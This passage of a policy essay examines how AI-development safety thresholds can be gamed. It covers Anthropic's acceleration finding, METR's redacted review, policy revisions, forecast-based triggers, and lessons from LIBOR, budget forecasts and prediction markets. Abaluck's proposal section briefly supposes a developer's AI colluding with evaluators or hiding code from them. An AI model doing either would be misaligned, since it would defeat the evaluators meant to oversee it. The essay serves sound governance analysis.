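In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said that the gain had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

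A reading of 1.97 under a threshold of 2 could mean that a company was trying to stay just below the threshold or that it really was just below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models covered, those of 15 July, were low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The public version gave readers little idea of how close the judgement was.

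On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models described the models' effect on the speed of the company's research as "in line with current trends". This is not very reassuring when the question is whether the trend itself has become too fast.

Anthropic then revised its position in the documents for its share offering. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner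 found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Letting the threshold depend on expectations has an advantage, because a trigger that waited for a benchmark to show faster progress would fire late, after the research behind that progress was over. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

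The company would have had reasons to announce the finding even without a safety policy. US law penalises a prospectus that leaves out important facts. Investors might also welcome the news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if this fails.

The finding also had few consequences for Anthropic. The company said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. Under its policy, it plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It also plans security research, alignment assessments and better internal testing of its safeguards. Some of this was already finished. By 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had met its goal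 of finding more weaknesses in its bioweapons safeguards than outside participants in its reward programmes found. In the policy, Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

### What METR could and could not show

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on training, staffing, AI use and unreleased models' benchmark scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask for or receive direct access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual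 requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR's main estimate is that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

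The estimate also depends on which models are included. Including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card gave about 1.7. Only Anthropic knows which unreleased models it has, so a regulator that relied on this index would have to trust the company to disclose them all.

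METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Someone who preferred the estimate of 1.4 could reasonably have concluded the opposite.

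Readers can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and arguably a good one for a company worried about the pace of AI, but a company that wanted to hide something could also give it. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. According to Brinsa, it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

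### Speed limits and self-reported measures

Some proposed laws would depend on similar information. Amodei wants his proposed speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know how much of the work AI was doing. Lorica (2026) argues in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's findings make it more urgent to define AI-driven self-improvement.

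Anthropic already publishes figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power, which could serve as a starting point. It plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor these figures.

Today, a high share of AI-led research suggests to investors that Anthropic is ahead. Under a legal speed limit, the company would want a low share instead, and it could probably get one without slowing down. For example, if the rule counted a project as human-led whenever a person approved the plan, staff could approve hundreds of AI-written plans a day.

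Staff surveys would be even easier to influence, since employees know what their employer would like to hear. Even without that pressure, the results are hard to interpret. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it cited a small staff survey whose questions were not detailed enough. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey or interview the staff instead.

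### Rewriting the rule

A company that dislikes what a threshold requires can also change the policy. Anthropic has done this several times, and the table shows some of the main changes.

| Version | Date | Selected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards were not ready for the next capability level |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed six months between full assessments instead of three; an AI's ability to survive and copy itself now led to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards |
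| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a further threshold for weapons and split the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Dropped sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with published goals and risk reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The version under which Anthropic declared its research threshold met |

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. On 2 November, Anthropic said it was considering further policy updates to preserve human control over the building of new models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026).

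OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

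A sensible argument for this clause is that one company's strict safeguards may prevent little harm if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival's system was dangerous and whether its safeguards were comparable, and it would save money by finding against the rival. If several companies had such clauses, one careless release could lead each of them to weaken its safeguards in turn.

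Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, defends revising it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He always saw the first policy as a draft, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat it as permanent. The early thresholds were guesses about a technology nobody understood well. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent harm and late enough to persuade governments.

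Karnofsky also argues that a rigid rule can make a company less safe. Anthropic's old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next level, which the company's leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic, and he thought it would be a bad idea for Anthropic to do this while its rivals carried on. He adds that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter rather than its purpose.

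He argues that the prospect of such a demanding response affected Anthropic's judgement, and writes that the company's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". The falsification model would predict this. Anthropic's February revision made reaching a threshold much less burdensome, which may help to explain why the company could declare its research threshold met so readily in November.

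Critics reply that a commitment is only useful if a company honors it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and said so, but Karnofsky accepts that the company bears responsibility for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. If the company can drop a requirement because it can't meet it in time, outsiders can't rely on the requirements that remain. Flexible wording makes this worse, because it makes it easier for a company to persuade itself of what it wants to believe. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, similarly complained that version 2.0 of the policy replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer descriptions.

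Timing is some of the critics' best evidence. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers eight days before it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out the short gap between the two events. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and that protecting against them in the time available would have been unrealistic. This may well be true, but a company that only wanted to pass its own test would have made the same change.

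Karnofsky thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change all policies. But under a voluntary policy, the company that wants the change also decides whether its reasons are good. His narrower claim, that the old thresholds were badly designed, is more convincing.

### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, had the same problem for decades. It was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and by 2012 it helped determine the payments on at least $300 trillion of loans and other contracts. Each working day, the British Bankers' Association, a trade group, asked a panel of banks what interest rate they could borrow at just before 11 a.m. A bank could answer without having borrowed anything, so its answer was often a matter of opinion.

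Two groups inside the banks had separate reasons to distort these answers. Traders held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, so they wanted it higher on some days and lower on others. On a $10 billion contract covering three months, a change of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) was worth $250,000. Britain's financial regulator found that between 2005 and 2009 Barclays traders made at least 257 requests for favorable submissions to LIBOR and its euro equivalent, some on behalf of traders at other banks.

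Managers had a different motive, which was always to submit lower rates. The association published each bank's answer, and during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 a high rate suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to the bank that submitted it. Managers at Barclays therefore told staff to submit lower rates. Banks were lending so little to one another by then that even an honest answer would have involved a lot of guesswork.

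The association's main defence was to ignore extreme answers. For US dollars, it long used a panel of 16 banks. It ranked their quotes from lowest (*q*₁) to highest (*q*₁₆), dropped the bottom four and the top four, and averaged the rest:

LIBOR = (*q*₅ + *q*₆ + … + *q*₁₂) / 8.

Suppose the honest quotes are 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.16 percent. The middle eight run from 3.05 to 3.12, and their average is 3.085. If the bank with the lowest quote submits 3.50 instead of 3.01, the rule drops its false quote. But every other bank moves down one place in the ranking, so the middle eight run from 3.06 to 3.13 and LIBOR rises by one basis point, to 3.095. A quote of 3.13 would have had the same effect. The bank with the highest quote can't raise the rate.

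Several banks together can do more. The table shows what happens if the banks with the lowest honest quotes all submit 3.50.

| Colluding banks | Rise in the trimmed average (basis points) | Rise in an ordinary average of all 16 (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The effect jumps at the fifth bank because the rule can drop only four high quotes. With five or more banks, at least one false quote counts towards the average, and the banks gain more by exaggerating more. Trimming also did not counter the managers' motive during the crisis, since many banks wanted to look healthy at the same time and could all submit low quotes without agreeing to.

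In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to British and US authorities, and its chief executive resigned within days. UBS paid $1.5 billion that December and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015. Penalties for all the banks came to around $9 billion.

Prosecutors had less success against individuals. In 2015 a London jury convicted Tom Hayes, who had traded at UBS and Citigroup, and he spent more than five years in prison. The UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025 because the trial judge had not properly let the jury decide whether the submissions were genuine opinions. In 2022 a US appeals court had overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders. It held that prosecutors had not proved the bank's submissions false, since the bank might have been able to borrow at the rates it submitted. A prosecutor who accused an AI company of misjudging its own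 acceleration would face a similar problem, especially if the company had called its assessment uncertain.

Britain first tried to repair LIBOR. It made manipulating the rate a specific crime. The banks' individual quotes also stayed secret for three months, which gave managers less reason to submit low ones. But banks often did too little real borrowing for anyone to check the quotes against. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that for one currency and loan length, the panel banks had made only fifteen relevant transactions in all of 2016.

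Regulators therefore replaced LIBOR with rates calculated from actual transactions, and the last panel of banks stopped submitting dollar quotes in June 2023. The main US replacement, SOFR, is based on more than a trillion dollars of overnight loans a day. A trader who wants to move it has to lend or borrow real money at a bad price. However, lenders in this market hold US government bonds as security, so SOFR, unlike LIBOR, does not reflect how risky they think the banks are.

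AI regulators could accept a similar tradeoff. Records of how a company used its chips are closer to SOFR because they show what the company did, but they don't show how fast its models will improve. Anthropic's November finding was closer to a LIBOR quote, but only Anthropic could make it, so there were no other findings to average it with.

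## Forecasts by experts and crowds

Anthropic's November finding rested on the company's own forecast. A regulator could instead use forecasts from people or AI models outside the company, and act before a danger showed up in any test. At present such forecasts reach governments only as advice, which ministers can ignore. For example, participants in a competition held by the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, turned five AI forecasts into 29 policy briefs. If a forecast were used as a trigger, the government would be obliged to act on it.

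### Abaluck's proposal

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) describes how a forecast could trigger a pause in AI development. A government agency or an outside body would build several AI forecasting models, called evaluators, and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would separately estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months. If the probability rose too high, the developer would have to pause until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a set period.

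The forecasts are conditional on the developer continuing with its current plans. In Abaluck's example, an evaluator assumes that OpenAI releases "GPT-7" before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The evaluator then estimates the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident to which access to GPT-7 contributed substantially kills at least a million people. Abaluck leaves the threshold open. He thinks that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action, but that a much smaller risk could also justify a shutdown.

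He prefers AI evaluators because they can read everything and update their forecasts constantly. By his own analysis, though, the best models in June 2026 forecast only about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He would therefore add occasional forecasts by superforecasters until the models catch up. He would also test the evaluators on events that happen often, such as model releases. New events make a better test than old ones, because the answers to old questions may have leaked to the models. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on claims that AI has matched superforecasters on questions with known answers.

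Abaluck proposes several safeguards against manipulation. A developer might hide information, so he wants audits to check that its records are complete, and penalties that include criminal liability and losing permission to train frontier models. A developer's AI might collude with an evaluator, so he would use evaluators of different origins and keep developers from knowing which ones. An AI might also hide code from the evaluators, and he thinks this probably can't be entirely prevented.

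These measures mostly protect the information that the evaluators receive. Abaluck does not discuss whether the evaluators, or the superforecasters who assist them, would get their best scores by being honest.

### How a score can reward a false alarm

One common scoring rule, the squared-error score, gives a forecaster a penalty of (*f* − *y*)². Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of

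*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

She can't change the first term, so she does best by setting *f* equal to *p*, which makes the second term zero. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't change *p*, but triggers are meant to change it. Suppose a forecast of 10 percent or more triggers measures that cut a risk to 2 percent. A forecaster who believes the risk is 8 percent without the measures expects a penalty of 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074, if she reports 8 percent. If she reports 10 percent, she triggers the measures and expects a penalty of 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.08², or 0.026. Overstating the risk lowers her expected penalty because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is 2 percent than when it is 8 percent.

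With these numbers, anyone who believes the risk is above about 2.7 percent does best by forecasting exactly 10 percent. This includes someone who believes it is 30 percent, because she knows the measures will take effect and wants her forecast to be as close as possible to 2 percent. The forecasts would bunch at the threshold, so the regulator could not tell a risk of 3 percent from one of 30 percent.

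The score can also reward a forecaster for not raising an alarm, if the response to the alarm would make the outcome harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster is 95 percent sure that a developer will reach some capability within a year, but a forecast of 90 percent or more would trigger restrictions that cut the probability to 60 percent. An honest forecast of 95 percent has an expected penalty of 0.36, while a forecast of 89 percent has an expected penalty of 0.05.

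Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule, the usual kind, won't solve this. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that every such rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast over the only accurate one. For yes-or-no questions, they find rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. These rules don't carry over easily to triggers, because a forecast's influence jumps at the threshold.

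Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 12 percent without the measures and 2 percent with them, and a forecast of 10 percent or more triggers them. Any forecast that triggers the measures will then be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the similar example of officials imposing social distancing because Covid cases are forecast to rise. Like Abaluck, they recommend conditional forecasts, which give one figure for the risk with the measures and another for the risk without them. The two figures can both be right.

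But Boeken and colleagues also show that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to make conditional forecasts honest. The forecaster who believes the risk is 8 percent could say that it is 10 percent without the measures and 2 percent with them. Once the measures are adopted, only her second figure is scored, and nobody can test the false one. Her expected penalty is 0.020, even lower than before. Abaluck's plan has the same weakness, because a pause would prevent the release that the forecast assumed, so nobody could show that the forecast was too high.

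There are some possible remedies:

- Score forecasters against one another, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes. In a simple version, one forecaster says 10 percent and triggers the measures, while another honestly says 8 percent. Their expected penalties are 0.026 and 0.023, so the honest forecaster wins. Making the world more predictable no longer pays, because it helps the rival too.
- Choose the response partly at random, so that every option has some chance. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites a 2011 proof that this can produce accurate conditional forecasts. However, the regulator would sometimes have to ignore an alarm about a possible catastrophe.
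- Pay forecasters a fixed fee and penalise them if an audit finds that they misreported, as Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests. The auditor would need a good idea of the true probability, and Chan concedes that a wrong forecast may look just as plausible. He also doesn't know how to impose such a penalty on an AI.

### Panels, platforms and distant questions

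A forecaster may also care about the response itself, or work for someone who does. For rare events, scoring would give her little reason to be honest. Suppose she pays $100,000 times her squared-error penalty. If she believes that the annual risk of a disaster is 5 percent but reports 1 percent, this costs her an average of $160. Even if 5 percent is correct, there is a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, in which case her forecasts will look fine. Abaluck's tests on frequent events would show whether a forecaster is skilled, but she could forecast model releases honestly and still misreport the risk of a disaster.

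A panel's forecast depends on who is on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey forecasts from April and May 2026 of when an AI model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. Whoever picked the panel could therefore move a trigger by years without any forecaster changing their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a change in a combined forecast may come entirely from a change in who is forecasting. A trigger could therefore also move gradually as people join and leave the panel.

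The survey also covered artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial AI system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25 percent chance of later than 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047. If these forecasts can't be scored until around 2050, scoring will not give people making forecasts in 2026 an incentive to be accurate.

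Shorter-term forecasts can be checked sooner, and the results can be embarrassing. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, again at 80 percent success, was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This forecast would have been a poor basis for a trigger even without manipulation. The experts also have limited time for the surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three.

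On an open platform, anyone can join the crowd. Suppose 100 forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, with a median of about 10 percent. If 20 newcomers enter zero, the median falls to about 8 percent. The platform could give more weight to people with good records, but a patient group could build up good records on questions it didn't care about.

Disputes over a question's wording can matter as much as the forecasts. In Abaluck's example, people could argue for years over whether GPT-7 was a "substantial contributing factor" in an outbreak. The institute avoids this problem in its question about general intelligence by using the panel's later opinion as the answer. But if a trigger depended on that answer, panel members could make their own forecasts come true. Such questions are also easy to misread. The institute revised the report it discusses in *Introducing LEAP* after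 readers found an error involving one.

### Official budget forecasts

For decades, governments have made forecasts that determine whether they must do something painful. If a finance ministry predicts that a deficit will disappear by itself, ministers don't have to raise taxes or cut spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, budget balances were worse than forecast by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. Governments were also more over-optimistic during booms, which they tended to treat as permanent.

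Euro countries have to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Their two-year forecasts overestimated the budget balance by about 0.9 percent of GDP more than other countries' forecasts did. The differences at one and three years were not statistically significant. Euro countries' two-year overestimates grew by 0.5 percent of GDP for each percent that output was above trend, about twice the figure for all 33 countries together. Frankel concludes that governments met the rule by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies.

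The countries that adopted the euro differ in many other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. But Frankel also looked at countries in the five years before they joined, when admission depended on their actual deficits. Their growth forecasts were too optimistic, but he found no such bias in their budget forecasts. This fits his explanation, because an optimistic budget forecast would not have got them admitted.

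Some governments err toward pessimism instead. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target.

Using an independent forecaster helps, but politicians can still manipulate the assumptions it has to make. US politicians have passed tax cuts with expiry dates while saying publicly that they intended to extend the cuts. The Congressional Budget Office had to assume that the cuts would expire, so it forecast a limited loss of revenue. An AI developer could similarly give Abaluck's evaluators a plan full of safeguards that it expected to drop. The evaluators might notice, since they would also read the developer's internal notes.

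### Chile's expert panels

Frankel presents Chile, which depends heavily on copper exports, as a model for other countries. Since 2000 its government has set a target for the structural balance, which is roughly what the budget balance would be if the copper price and the economy were at their long-run levels. When copper is expensive, the government has to save the extra revenue. Because a higher estimate of the long-run price lets it spend more, two panels of outside experts supply the forecasts behind the estimates, one for copper and one for the economy's trend output.

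Diario Oficial's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2026) contains the current rules. Experts join a public register. An independent fiscal council proposes candidates, and the finance minister draws on them to bring each panel to at least 20 members. Members are unpaid and normally serve at most six years. Legislators and most government employees can't join. If fewer than 15 members submit forecasts, the government must consult the panel again. The council observes the opening meetings and checks the calculations.

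Each member of the copper panel forecasts the price for each of the next ten years. The budget office (Dipres) averages each member's ten figures, drops the highest and lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest. Its *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 24 experts gave averages from 415 to 631 US cents a pound, and the result was 537. If a member in the middle of the range had raised her average by 50 cents, the result would have risen by only about 2 cents.

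The other panel has less control over its result. Its members forecast unemployment, inflation and non-mining output. The finance ministry again drops the highest and lowest figures, but then puts the averages into its own statistical model to calculate trend output. The budget office has to publish the model's code. It also publishes every member's forecasts and arguments without names, which makes members harder to pressure but prevents outsiders from checking any member's record.

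Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were, if anything, too pessimistic. The budget balance was better than the one-year-ahead forecast by an average of 1.4 percent of GDP. He credits the panels and the rules around them, but most of his Chilean data, which cover 1977 to 2009, predate that system. The stronger evidence is that Chile saved most of its copper windfall between 2003 and 2008, whereas many governments with similar windfalls have spent theirs.

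The recent record is much worse. By the end of 2025, Chile had missed its structural target three years in a row, and USS (2026), an analysis from a Chilean university, describes revenue as systematically overestimated in recent years. The budget office, rather than the panels, forecasts revenue. By October 2025 it had cut its forecast for that year by 1.3 percent of GDP, the fiscal council's president told Congress (transcribed in Senado, 2025). Most of the shortfall was in non-mining taxes. The office first projected a structural deficit of 1.1 percent of GDP for 2025 and raised this to 2.2 percent in October. Dipres' *Para perfeccionar la regla fiscal* (2026) gives 3.55 percent.

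The council had warned throughout 2025 that the revenue forecasts were optimistic, according to La Segunda (2026), but it could not replace them. It also questioned a forecast that a law against tax evasion would eventually raise 1.47 percent of GDP a year, when the International Monetary Fund had found that similar reforms raised about 0.5 percent. This does not prove that officials distorted the figures on purpose. The panels could protect only the numbers they helped produce, and the government still controlled another, equally important forecast.

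A boom can also sway independent experts. The copper panel's estimate rose from 409 cents for the 2025 budget to 438 for 2026 and 537 for 2027, nearly a third in two years, although the method is supposed to filter out temporary price swings. The experts may be right, since several expect demand from electric cars and data centres to keep prices high. When the estimate reached 438, the council advised the government not to base permanent spending on it, in case later panels lowered it.

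## Prediction-market prices

A prediction market pays people to correct a forecast they think is wrong. Nobody has to pick a panel, because anyone who thinks the price is too high can try to make money by selling. A regulator could use such a price as an indicator, for example by requiring extra safeguards whenever the market put the chance of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack within a year above 10 percent. But a company that would have to pay for the safeguards could also trade, and it might care much more about avoiding them than about its trading losses.

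### What it costs to move a price

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 20 cents, people who think the event is more than 20 percent likely have a reason to buy, and people who think it is less likely have a reason to sell. Traders and journalists therefore read the price as a probability of about 20 percent.

Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade and raises the price as people buy. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, built one from a scoring rule. Each trader replaces the market's current probability with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives

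*b* × ln(new probability / old probability),

using the probabilities of whatever actually happened. If the result is negative, she has lost that amount. The number *b* sets the depth of the market, and a larger *b* makes the price more expensive to move.

Suppose a manipulator moves the price from 20 to 50 percent. If the event doesn't happen, she loses *b* × ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47*b*, which is also what she pays up front. If it does happen, she gains 0.92*b*. If 20 percent was the right probability, her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.47*b* − 0.2 × 0.92*b*, or about 0.19*b*. If *b* is $10,000, she would pay $4,700 and expect to lose about $1,900.

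This is tiny compared with what a response might be worth. The rival company in the falsification model would gain $50 million from a false alarm, and *b* would have to be about $260 million for its expected loss to be that large. By Hanson's formula, funding the market maker for a market of this size, starting at 20 percent, could cost the sponsor an expected $130 million.

Suppressing an alarm about an unlikely disaster is cheaper still. Suppose the true risk is 2 percent and the trigger fires above 1 percent. With a *b* of $10,000, pushing the price down to 1 percent has an expected cost of $39. The manipulator would lose about $6,900 if the disaster happened, but a company that had caused a disaster would face more serious consequences than that loss.

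Many large markets, including Polymarket, use an order book instead, in which traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices. To raise the price from 20 to 50 cents, a manipulator has to buy every share offered below 50 cents. No formula gives the cost in advance, because traders can add or withdraw offers at any moment.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses 174 million trades to estimate how much net buying or selling accompanies a price move. Where an effect was detectable, about $22,000 typically accompanied a move of five percentage points. The figure was about $110,000 for sports and $8,000 for technology, the category closest to AI. The trader receives contracts that she can sell later, so these sums are not losses.

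All these figures leave out how other traders respond. If they still think 20 percent is right, they can push the price back down from 50 percent, and with Hanson's market maker they expect to gain exactly the 0.19*b* that the manipulator expects to lose. If they did this every day for a month and she raised the price again each time, her expected loss would grow from $1,900 to about $58,000. Economists disagree about how reliably other traders correct a manipulated price.

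### Whether other traders correct the price

The disagreement became public in 2003, when the US Defense Department was planning the Policy Analysis Market to forecast political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as a market for betting on terrorism, and the department cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded. Sample contracts on the project's website, including one on the assassination of Yasser Arafat, had encouraged that impression, but *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out that the market would not have let people bet on where or when terrorists would attack. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected instead that manipulating a market with few participants could create false security or false alarm.

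Robin Hanson, who had helped design the market, argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. A manipulator trades for reasons unrelated to how likely the event is, so on average she loses money to better-informed traders. The chance to win that money gives others a reason to research the question and trade on what they learn. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he even welcomes rich manipulators with a political agenda, provided that almost anyone can trade against them.

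*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a formal model in which a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. The traders do know the target's average value and allow for it, so that average has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because it increases the profits from being well informed.

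Laboratory experiments have had mixed results. In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra if the price was high, but the other traders adjusted and prices were no less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in what outside observers would conclude from the price. These traders tried to manipulate it but did not make the observers' forecasts worse. In a later experiment that Porter also worked on, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, well-funded traders whose only goal was to manipulate the price made it uninformative and misled the people relying on it.

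The best historical evidence for Hanson's side comes from elections. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied two apparent attacks on a 2004 contract on George W. Bush's re-election. In October, a single investor's sales cut the price from 54 to 10 within minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the cumulative loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. After a smaller attack in September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover to the same degree.

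Rhode and Strumpf also collected betting odds from New York, where party operatives bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet $158 million in these markets (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Newspapers often accused the parties of betting to make their candidates look stronger, but after the alleged attacks the odds returned to near their old level within days. Finally, they made random trades in a 2000 election market, amounting to about 2 percent of its total volume. Prices typically recovered within hours.

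Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment and found that distortions can last. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to have their price raised by five points, lowered by five points or left alone. Manifold used its own currency, which users could convert into donations to charity. Many of the markets were about AI. The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and no trade cost more than about $2.

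The trades immediately moved prices in the raised and lowered groups 10 points further apart. Other traders had removed about 25 percent of this gap after a week and 31 percent after 30 days. After 60 days, they had removed 41 percent of it in the markets still open.

In the markets with the most trading in the previous 24 hours, about half of the distortion was gone after a week, compared with about a fifth in other markets. Prices also recovered more in markets with more traders (33 percent against 17 percent) and on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site (47 percent against 23 percent). These last two differences are statistically less certain, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign any of these features at random. A second experiment, in 110 markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results over six days.

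Their model suggests two reasons why a distortion can last. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop trading before fully correcting the price. They also learn from the price. A trader who thought an event was 20 percent likely and sees it trading at 25 cents may conclude that someone else knows something. A jump to 70 cents would probably be less persuasive.

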